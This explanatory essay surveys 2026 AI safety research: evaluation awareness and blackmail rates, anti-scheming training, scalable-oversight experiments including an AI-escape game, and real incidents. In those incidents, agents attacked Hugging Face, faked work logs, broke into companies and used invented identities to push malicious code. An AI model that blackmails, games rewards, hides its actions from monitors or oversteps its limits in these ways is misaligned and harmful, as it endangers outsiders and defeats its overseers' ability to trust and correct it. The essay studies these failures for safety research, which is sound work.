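Evaluation awareness complicates all these experiments, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently, as hospital staff do when they know they are being observed. Anthropic looked for this in the blackmail scenario by asking Claude Opus 4 to decide, before it acted, whether the situation was real. The model attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test.

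The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, since whatever made the model suspect a test could also have made it more careful. But if the difference is entirely due to recognition, a model that recognises 20% of tests would have a measured blackmail rate of 0.2 × 6.5% + 0.8 × 55.1%, or about 45%. If a later version recognised 95% of tests, the measured rate would fall to about 9%, even though the later model would be just as likely as the earlier one to blackmail someone when it believed the situation was real.

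This possibility makes it harder to interpret the best-known attempt to train the problem away. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on training models against scheming, which means pursuing a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The researchers taught o3 and o4-mini a short set of principles, including a ban on covert actions, and trained them to reason about these principles before acting. A covert action here means deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task.

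They then measured covert actions in 26 evaluations that differed from the training material. The rate fell about thirtyfold for both models, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Some serious failures remained, but few safeguards in this field have had a measured effect this large.

However, the models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be in an alignment test. Schoen and colleagues edited this reasoning and let the model continue from it. Covert actions became less common when the edited reasoning said the situation was a test, and more common when it said it was not. This experiment is stronger evidence than Anthropic's comparison because the researchers changed the model's stated belief themselves. They concluded that awareness of being tested might explain at least part of the improvement. Nobody knows how large that part is, so the true reduction could be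 close to thirtyfold or much smaller.

Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look better. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes delayed its shutdown because it took the order for a puzzle. In the fictional laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro said in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation, more than any other model. It also hid its sabotage more often than any other model, in 7 of those 12 runs and 4 of the other 8, so the suspicion seems to have made little difference. These numbers are very small, though, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

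The problem remains in newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "metagaming", which is when a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI revised the card six days after publication to stress that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should take evaluation awareness into account.

### Whether compliance rises with capability

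These problems might disappear by themselves if models became more obedient as they became more capable. Li and colleagues tested whether this happens by running their 40 scenarios on older and newer models from nine product families.

| Family | Older model's rate of violations | Newer model's rate of violations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| GLM | 30.4% | 25.0% |
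| Qwen (large) | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 32.5% | 33.8% |
| MiniMax M | 42.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen (small) | 39.2% | 43.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 55.6% | 43.8% |
| Grok | 40.0% | 62.8% |

The rate fell in five families and rose in four, and the average rose only slightly, from 31.5% to 32.8%. Only the increases for GPT and Grok were too large to attribute to chance. There was no clear pattern by model size either. The larger of OpenAI's two open models broke more constraints than the smaller one, 36.2% against 28.8%, while the larger of the two newer Qwen models broke fewer.

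How often models broke constraints varied much more between developers than between model generations. The newest Claude and Grok models are both highly capable, but one never broke a constraint in 80 runs and the other broke one in most of its 78. This suggests that training has so far mattered more than capability, which is encouraging because developers control training. But it is weak evidence about far more capable models.

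A weak model can also look obedient because it fails at the task. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, gpt-oss-20b often used none of the work tools, so some of its apparent compliance was inaction. If researchers count only completed violations, violation rates may rise with capability even when models are no more inclined to break rules.

On 28 September 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack targets software in order to reach the people who rely on it.

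A higher rate may mean that Astra is more inclined to attack, or only that it is better at attacking. Suppose two models each attempt an attack in 30% of runs, and one succeeds in 20% of its attempts and the other in 90%. The first completes an attack in 6% of runs and the second in 27%, although both are equally inclined to try. The distinction hardly matters to the people whose software is at risk, but developers would need it to decide whether to change Astra's training or tighten its external limits.

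By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* states that Astra is less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 tasks produced 34 serious flags for Astra, about one in every 1,600 tasks, and 73 for Sol. However, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often.

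Both results can be true. A model may break rules less often across a wide range of tasks but more often in the few where breaking them is tempting and within its ability. OpenAI's figures are better evidence about the average task, while the institute's are better evidence about the dangerous ones. An overseer who saw only the average could reasonably trust Astra more than Sol, and might then give Astra access to the systems where it is the riskier of the two.

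Researchers may also find it harder to establish why a model broke a rule. Much of the evidence in these experiments comes from the model's written reasoning, including the notes that show it had read the rule. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade the monitors that read this reasoning, mostly in tests where they were instructed to. If later models did the same without instructions, researchers could no longer rely on written reasoning to establish what the models knew when they acted.

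## Experiments in which weaker overseers judge stronger systems

If people can't rely on what a model writes about its own reasoning, they have to judge its work. Methods meant to let a weaker overseer judge a stronger AI system's work are called scalable oversight. Researchers have begun to measure how the chance of successful oversight changes as the capability gap grows.

### Ratings for overseers and the systems they oversee

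Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game with a winner and gave the players Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. An overseer with a lower rating than its opponent wins with probability

1/(1 + 10^(gap/400)),

where the gap is the difference between their ratings. Equal players each win half the time. An overseer that is 200 points behind wins about 24% of games, and one that is 400 points behind wins 1 in 11, or about 9%. At 800 points the figure is about 1%.

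These ratings measure skill at one game, which may not rise in step with general ability. Engels and colleagues expected that as general ability increases, skill would stay flat at first, then rise, then level off. For example, a bright toddler still loses at chess, and two superintelligent players of tic-tac-toe would always draw. They tested this with a game in which two players take turns to add between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 is sure to win, because whatever the opponent adds, the player will need only 1 to 4 more to reach 21. By the same reasoning, 11, 6 and 1 are also winning totals. Once a model has worked this out, greater intelligence can't improve its play. Models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings roughly followed the expected pattern.

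### Four oversight games

The main experiments used games closer to real oversight. In Mafia, five villagers talk and vote to find the one player secretly eliminating them. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a third judges them. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a working program and another inspects the program. In Wargames, a model playing an AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months. A second model plays its monitor, and a third decides what happens.

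The researchers measured each model's general ability using ratings from a public website where people vote on chatbots' answers. In three of the games, general ability helped overseers more than it helped their opponents. In Debate and Wargames, more capable opponents did hardly any better than less capable ones. In Backdoor Code, more capable models beat the inspector more often, but only because more of their faults worked. The working faults were no better hidden.

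### Nested oversight

Nested oversight might let people oversee a much stronger system in several steps. They use a weak system they trust to oversee a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, they trust the second system and use it to oversee a third, and so on.

Suppose a game gives the overseer a 600-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill on either side. People want to oversee a system 600 points more capable than the best one they trust. In one step, the system's extra ability cancels the overseer's advantage, and oversight succeeds half the time. With three steps, each system oversees the next, so each overseer faces a system only 200 points more capable, keeps a 400-point advantage and wins 10 times in 11. All three steps must succeed, which happens about 75% of the time. Ten steps do worse, at about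 65%, because there are more chances to fail. If the game gave the overseer no advantage, one step would succeed about 3% of the time and three steps only 1.4%, so adding steps would make oversight less likely to succeed.

Engels and colleagues fitted lines to their results and estimated the best that nesting could achieve when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

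| Game | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Overseen model | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseer | 9.4% |

Some of these figures are close to the 9% that the Elo formula gives, but only by coincidence, because the formula uses the gap in skill at the game, not the gap in general ability. Debate's 51.7% is much higher than the figures for the other games, but it is barely better than guessing. A judge who tosses a coin picks the right side half the time, whereas a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins. The estimates fall further as the gap widens, except that Debate levels off near 50%.

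The models in the study spanned only 274 points, so the researchers never observed a gap of 400. Overseers did better within the observed range. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest models could not clearly beat the weakest inspectors more than half the time. The estimates also treat the steps as independent, but if a system deceived its overseer and then became the next overseer, every later step would be worthless.

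The games also differ from real oversight in other ways. The models deceived because they were instructed to, and they only acted out an escape. The hidden faults were often obvious to people. Real debaters might also work together to deceive the judge. The study is therefore more useful as a way to measure oversight than as a source of exact rates.

### Debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a method of oversight in 2018, reasoning that a judge who couldn't find the flaw in an expert's answer may recognise it when a rival expert points it out. Debate works only if true arguments are easier to defend than false ones. Experimenters usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer the researchers assign, often a wrong one.

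Early results were mixed. Short debates in 2022 did not make judges more accurate. In 2023 and 2024, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the human judges' errors under consultancy happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrank when judges could read the text themselves. So some of the gain probably came from debaters finding useful quotations, not from judges reasoning better.

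Elasky and colleagues studied judges that could see everything. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. In the other two, the critic made no measurable difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. Rounds of argument after the first criticism added almost nothing. Five pairings can't establish a general rule, but developers could test in advance whether a critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and whether the judge checks the critic's objections.

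Human judges seem to benefit from debate more consistently than AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. About half of the participants began with a mistaken general belief. After people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser made no significant difference. When groups of people cast weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

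These gains are real, but each person was choosing between two statements, so 57.6% is only about 8 points better than guessing. The effect on weaker AI judges varied. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Both already scored far higher than the human judges, so they had less room to improve.

Debate's adversarial format may be hard for a weak judge to follow. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which the two models work through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, it helped the weakest judge by 6.3% on average but did slightly worse with stronger judges. The comparison used only one pair of advising models.

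#### Training on a judge's verdicts

A judge's task is harder when developers use its verdicts to train the stronger model, because training then rewards any wrong answer the judge accepts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. When the judge worked without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its scores rose while its accuracy fell.

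With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the known answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two results. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but accuracy also held up after the peak, which matters because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

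The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs its criticisms grew longer, and it won almost every case because the judge favoured length. Limiting criticisms to 150 words or fewer prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining complicated mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. Length is easy to notice and limit, but a more capable critic might find a bias that nobody has noticed, and exploiting it would be its nearest unblocked strategy.

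### Weak-to-strong generalization

Developers may also have to train a strong model on a weaker teacher's labels, some of which will be wrong. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI found that the strong model often did better than its teacher despite these errors, a result they called weak-to-strong generalization. With an adjusted training method, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2 came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks.

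The likely explanation is that the strong model has already learned much of the task, and the labels mainly indicate which task to do. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves, in a simplified mathematical setting, that weak labels can draw out something the strong model has already learned without erasing what it has learned about other tasks. The method should be less reliable when the teacher's mistakes follow a pattern, because a capable student might then learn to predict the teacher's labels, including the mistakes.

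Researchers measure success by how much the student closes the gap between the teacher's score and the score the student could reach with perfect labels. If those scores are 60% and 80%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent a week improving existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 0.97.

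This result is stronger evidence about automated research than about overseeing a highly capable system. The student and teacher models were both small, with about 4 billion and 0.5 billion parameters respectively. Anthropic found that the Claude agents had gamed the measure in ways it did not anticipate, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the results disappeared in production. The human researchers could also check the agents' work against an objective score, which overseers of less measurable work would lack.

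### Overseers who expect the system to be right

People who oversee a capable system usually have good reason to think it is right, which can make its errors harder to see. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested its effect with questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the AI model was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions, so anyone who always agreed with it would have scored 75%.

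In one study, 192 people questioned a model freely and then scored 71%, slightly worse than if they had always accepted its answers. Reading the model's arguments for both answers helped them when the model was wrong, but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

In another study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, after about 20 minutes of online research on each. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to check. This group scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, and a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. They may have taken support for some of the model's claims as support for its conclusion.

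Ten other people did the same research without seeing the model's answers and also averaged 73%. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers. Ten people are too few to show that overseers do better alone. The models in these studies date from 2023, but people would have even more reason to trust the answers of a newer model that was right more often, including its wrong ones.

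Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more encouraging experiment from 2022, in which people who consulted a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants were less accurate when they exchanged more than one message with the model. Some participants probably relied on their own knowledge where they had it and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy doesn't help once the model knows everything its overseer knows. Recchia and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the Debate results of Engels and colleagues. Question difficulty wasn't adjusted to the judge, so the more capable judges may have known more of the answers without being better at assessing arguments.

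### Calibrated conservatism

Designers can also accept that overseers will make mistakes and adjust how cautious a system is as those mistakes come to light. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, start with an agent that proposes several actions, including a safe fallback such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers score each action. The method picks the action with the highest value of

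U − λΔ,

where U is how much the agent values the action, Δ is the total amount by which the overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for the fallback, and λ is the level of caution.

Suppose the agent values an action at 0.9 and the fallback at 0.3, and Δ for the action is 2. When λ is 0.2, the action scores 0.5, which is higher than the fallback. When λ is 0.4, the action scores 0.1, so the method selects the fallback.

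After each action, λ rises if the action caused harm and falls if it didn't. With a target of 5% harmful actions and the step size from one of the experiments, λ rises by 0.285 after a harmful action and falls by 0.015 after a harmless one. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to undo the caution that one harmful action adds, which keeps the long-run rate of harmful actions at about 5%.

Overman and Bayati prove that after n actions the average rate of harm is at most

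α + (L/η + 1)/n,

where α is the target, η is the step size and L is how far λ would have to rise from its starting value before the method always chose the fallback. If L is 3 and η is 0.3, the rate could exceed the target by 11 percentage points after 100 actions but by only 1.1 after 1,000. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces.

The researchers tested the method on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each problem, and the most thorough had a 50% chance of containing a deliberate security flaw. Ten instances of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each solution with access to only part of the surrounding code.

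| Method | Flawed solutions accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the fallback | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets, but making the agent safer could greatly reduce its performance. Without oversight, the agent solved 17 percentage points more problems than the fallback did. With a 5% target, that lead shrank to 2.3 points. In a text-based adventure game, however, a 15% target cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward.

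The guarantee assumes that a harmless fallback is always available, that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from it, and that the system learns after each action whether harm occurred. It still holds approximately if reports of harm are late or contain random errors. But if an agent hides its harm, the reports will consistently understate it, and λ would keep falling while the harm continued. The researchers had set up the software test so that they knew which solutions contained a flaw. The method therefore reduces the need to predict harm but still requires someone to detect it afterwards.

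The guarantee also covers only the average rate of harmful actions, so a 5% target permits one in twenty, whether the harm is a small bug or an irreversible disaster. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to rare catastrophes and recommend separate monitoring for them.

### Whether checking stays easier than doing

Optimists point out that some work, such as a mathematical proof, can be easier to check than to do, so an overseer need not be as capable as the system it oversees. A result from one of the pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested supports this. The judge could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles and the model it judged could solve 62.5%, but a critic still made the judge's verdicts much more accurate. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge further, the model exploited it sooner, but another round of debate compensated for this.

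It is less clear that extra time helps, because doing research made the freelancers more confident in wrong answers. Checking work also isn't always easier than doing it. Recchia and colleagues cite research showing that language models often fail to find the error in a subtly incorrect program, even when they can write a correct one. Elasky and colleagues describe earlier research which found that larger models' answers are harder to criticise, but that larger models are also better at criticising. If models get better at criticising as fast as their answers get harder to criticise, a weak overseer can use one capable model to expose another's mistakes, provided the two models don't cooperate against the overseer.

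The falling success rates in all four oversight games support the pessimists, although those rates depend on extrapolation. Engels and colleagues also note that if a single failure would be permanent, the chance of staying in control shrinks with every round of oversight. Even with a 99% success rate per round, the chance of getting through 69 rounds without a failure is only about half.

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers could measure success because they already knew the right answers. An overseer can still be right in most cases despite the proof that no general test for harm exists, but when the right answers aren't known, people may not know how often it is wrong. Regulators have the same difficulty with better-informed firms, such as the German banks that used their own risk models.

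## Incidents of 2026 in which AI agents crossed limits

In real use, overseers have no answer key, and they may learn that a safeguard has failed only after an agent has got past it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that AI agents they were testing had acted against real companies or people. All three wanted to measure how well the agents could hack, so they had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity. The incidents therefore show how agents behaved with some safeguards removed, and most accounts of them come from the organisation that ran the test.

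### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program to obtain a secret string. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from one another and from the internet. Under their instructions, the agents could use only the specified flaw, and any other method would count as a failure.

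*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and they spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had made contact with one another through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

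Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

Within hours of starting the board, agents worked out how to produce the secret strings without exploiting anything. They didn't simply submit them, because they believed a scorer would read the record of their work and reject a string they had obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked. But OpenAI used no such scorer, and the strings alone would have earned full marks.

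Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents whose records they examined showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own work. About 7% of the records contained faked entries, all of them small tests as far as the investigators could tell. The agents were trying to deceive an overseer that did not exist. Many of them expected an inspection and responded by looking for ways to hide what they had done, as some rich taxpayers do when they face more audits.

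#### What the agents knew

The investigators checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that agents understood they were doing something unintended. Agents often wrote that the attack was unintended, and the investigators found none that had concluded it was part of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These agents' actions meet the test for a violation set out at the start, because the agents could state the limit, saw that it applied and could have stopped, although stopping would have meant failing the task.

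Some agents held back. One recognised malicious activity and refused to take part. Another kept using stolen access but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the plan when another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people into granting access). The models' training had evidently left them with some scruples, but these rarely changed what they did.

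No agent in these records tried to tell a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. One noticed exposed credentials and decided that reporting them was not its task. Others saw no easy way to report what they had found and did not look for one.

These findings are weaker because the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They used it because there were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and it made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them, so the investigation itself faced the risk that two models might cooperate against their overseer.

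The investigators also could not run the research model themselves, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on a discussion site, called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted a neutral body to have the same access and editorial independence as an air-crash investigator.

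#### What training had rewarded

OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to rebuild software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and received a high score. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its tools could not do this. It took control of the machine to change the time, and training rewarded that too.

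OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. It had also trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and thinks this taught them to look for partners where no such tool existed. These findings support METR's earlier suggestion that a habit learned in training can override a written instruction. They do not prove that the rewards caused the attack, since OpenAI did not train a comparison model without those rewards.

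### Three Claude models on the open internet

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company initially found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems.

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access but set no limits on where Claude could look. The machines were actually online, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environment. Claude therefore didn't have to break through any barrier to reach real companies, and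 it had not been told to leave them alone. The incidents mainly show how each model acted once it saw signs that its target was real.

| Model, oldest first | What it did | What it concluded | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of its data | The company was real, but in two runs it decided that the company must be part of the exercise | No |
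| Mythos 5 (one run) | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems | The internet might be real, but was probably simulated | No |
| Internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The company was real | Yes, after breaking in |

Mythos 5 came close to stopping early in the run, when it reasoned that if this was the real internet, publishing the software would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the genuine certificates that secured its connections, and partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. When automated scanners began to install the software, it took them for part of the exercise. It is unclear from the record whether Mythos 5 was looking for an excuse to continue or had made an honest mistake, since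 either might lead to the same reasoning.

Anthropic thinks the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. This is convincing for much of what the models did, since they were told to attack and misinformed about where they were, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says that models which recognised a real system and kept going assumed it was part of the challenge, but its own account attributes that assumption to only two of the four runs.

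The newest of the three models behaved best, and Anthropic cautiously says this would fit a pattern of more advanced models responding more appropriately. But if one of the three stopped for reasons unrelated to its age, it had a one in three chance of being the newest. The models also faced different scenarios with different clues. The newest model broke into a company before it stopped, which was further than Anthropic wanted it to go.

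### AISI's 122 runs

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, mainly so that they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs.

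In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence that any of the agents' actions had caused real harm.

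Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid social engineering. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. AISI was relying on rules the models had learned in training, which the agents followed in most runs but broke in about a fifth of Mythos 5's runs. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. The faulty prompt can't explain every case, because some agents misbehaved when they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

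The 19 actions were not independent, since most came from a single line of activity by one agent. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The figures may therefore overstate the difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because one run could have led to several others.

It is also uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people, according to the technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The agent's concealment suggests that it expected the maintainer to object, but a simulated maintainer could object too, so the concealment doesn't settle the question.

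### Rival explanations

The clearest sign of a deliberate violation is that an agent objects to an action and then takes it anyway. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did this. In June, another OpenAI model questioned whether it should spend test currency that belonged to someone else and then spent it, though the case came to light only in September. In October, OpenAI agents disabled safety monitoring in two cases that the company could not yet explain, so it is too early to count them as evidence for or against any explanation.

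Misread instructions explain less of the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents whose reasoning the investigators checked did not think the attack was part of the task. Still, instructions seem to make a large difference. When OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and software it uses in its coding product, attacks on systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of their previous rate in preliminary experiments. If the agents already knew that the attack was out of scope, the new instructions probably worked more by making them give the limit greater weight relative to finishing the task than by telling them about it. A single sentence had a similar effect on o3 in the shutdown tests. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so its result doesn't show how much either contributed.

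The Claude models' belief that they were in a simulation best explains much of what they did. Such a belief had the opposite effect in the blackmail experiment, where Claude Opus 4 behaved far better when it said it was in a test. The two results are compatible because a model that suspects a test of its ethics has a reason to behave well, while in a hacking exercise it is expected to attack. A rule against harming real people protects them only if the model can tell that they are real. Mythos 5 could not or did not tell, and part of its evidence for a simulation was the year on a computer's clock.

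The last explanation is that the agents were too persistent. The security researcher Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" and applies the term to the AISI case in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The name suggests a genie that grants a wish to the letter, regardless of what the wisher would have wanted. Several findings support this explanation. OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent, and agents that worked on a task for longer were more likely to join the message board. Mythos 5 failed many times to get a phone number and an email account before it could publish its software. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also describes a model for long tasks that failed, during limited internal use, in ways the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, added tests and monitoring,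 and then restored limited access.

Persistence and deliberate violation can both apply to the same act. The mechanic who ground two bolts without his fire extinguishers wanted to finish the job, and he also broke a rule he knew. Persistence explains why the agents on the message board kept looking for a way to succeed, but not why they gave so little weight to the limits on their task once they had found one. The behaviour that training had rewarded explains that better. None of the reports found an agent with a hidden aim of its own, such as escaping for good or harming people. That is reassuring about the agents' motives, although the effect on Hugging Face would have been much the same with or without a hidden aim.

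### How representative the incidents are

The share of runs in which agents crossed a limit varied widely. Agents did so in 6 of 141,006 runs in Anthropic's review, or about 1 in 23,500, and in 10 of 122 runs in AISI's tests, or about 1 in 12. At OpenAI, 700 of tens of thousands of agents were attackers, which would be at most 3.5% if there were at least 20,000 agents.

Much of the variation probably comes from differences in opportunity. All of AISI's agents had open internet access, while OpenAI's agents had to get past a barrier first. Among the 533 agents active on the message board around the time of the attack, over 90% joined in. These agents were not typical, since most had found the board while looking for a way to cheat. But their behaviour shows that the average rate can be low even when the rate among agents with both a motive and the means is very high. Controlled tests of GPT-6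 Astra had shown a similar contrast between average and dangerous tasks.

People also hear mainly about incidents that reached an outsider or set off an alarm. Two of the three organisations that Claude had broken into had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading companies' agents, including escapes from tests, invented results and actions users had not wanted. Axios reports that Meta, too, has said its models hacked real systems during testing. These reports suggest that the problem isn't confined to one company, but nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many runs they cover.

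The incidents do not show how the same models behave in ordinary use. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did. OpenAI later ran its usual automatic reviewer on some of the transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. Both claims are plausible, but they come from the companies that sell the models. They also concern filters and reviewers, which can stop an agent from carrying out a plan without making it less willing to form one.

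### What the people running the tests missed

With the filters off, protecting outsiders depended mostly on containment and monitoring. At OpenAI, the agents broke through the containment. At Anthropic, containment was missing and nobody knew, while AISI had chosen to leave internet access open. Monitoring might have limited the damage, but all three organisations discovered the incidents afterwards.

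| Organisation | When the activity began | When the organisation discovered it | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 July, when agents reached the internet | 20 July | An alert about other activity inside OpenAI, followed by a match with Hugging Face's own findings |
| Anthropic | April | 24 July | A review that followed OpenAI's disclosure |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | An alert about unusual data leaving its systems |

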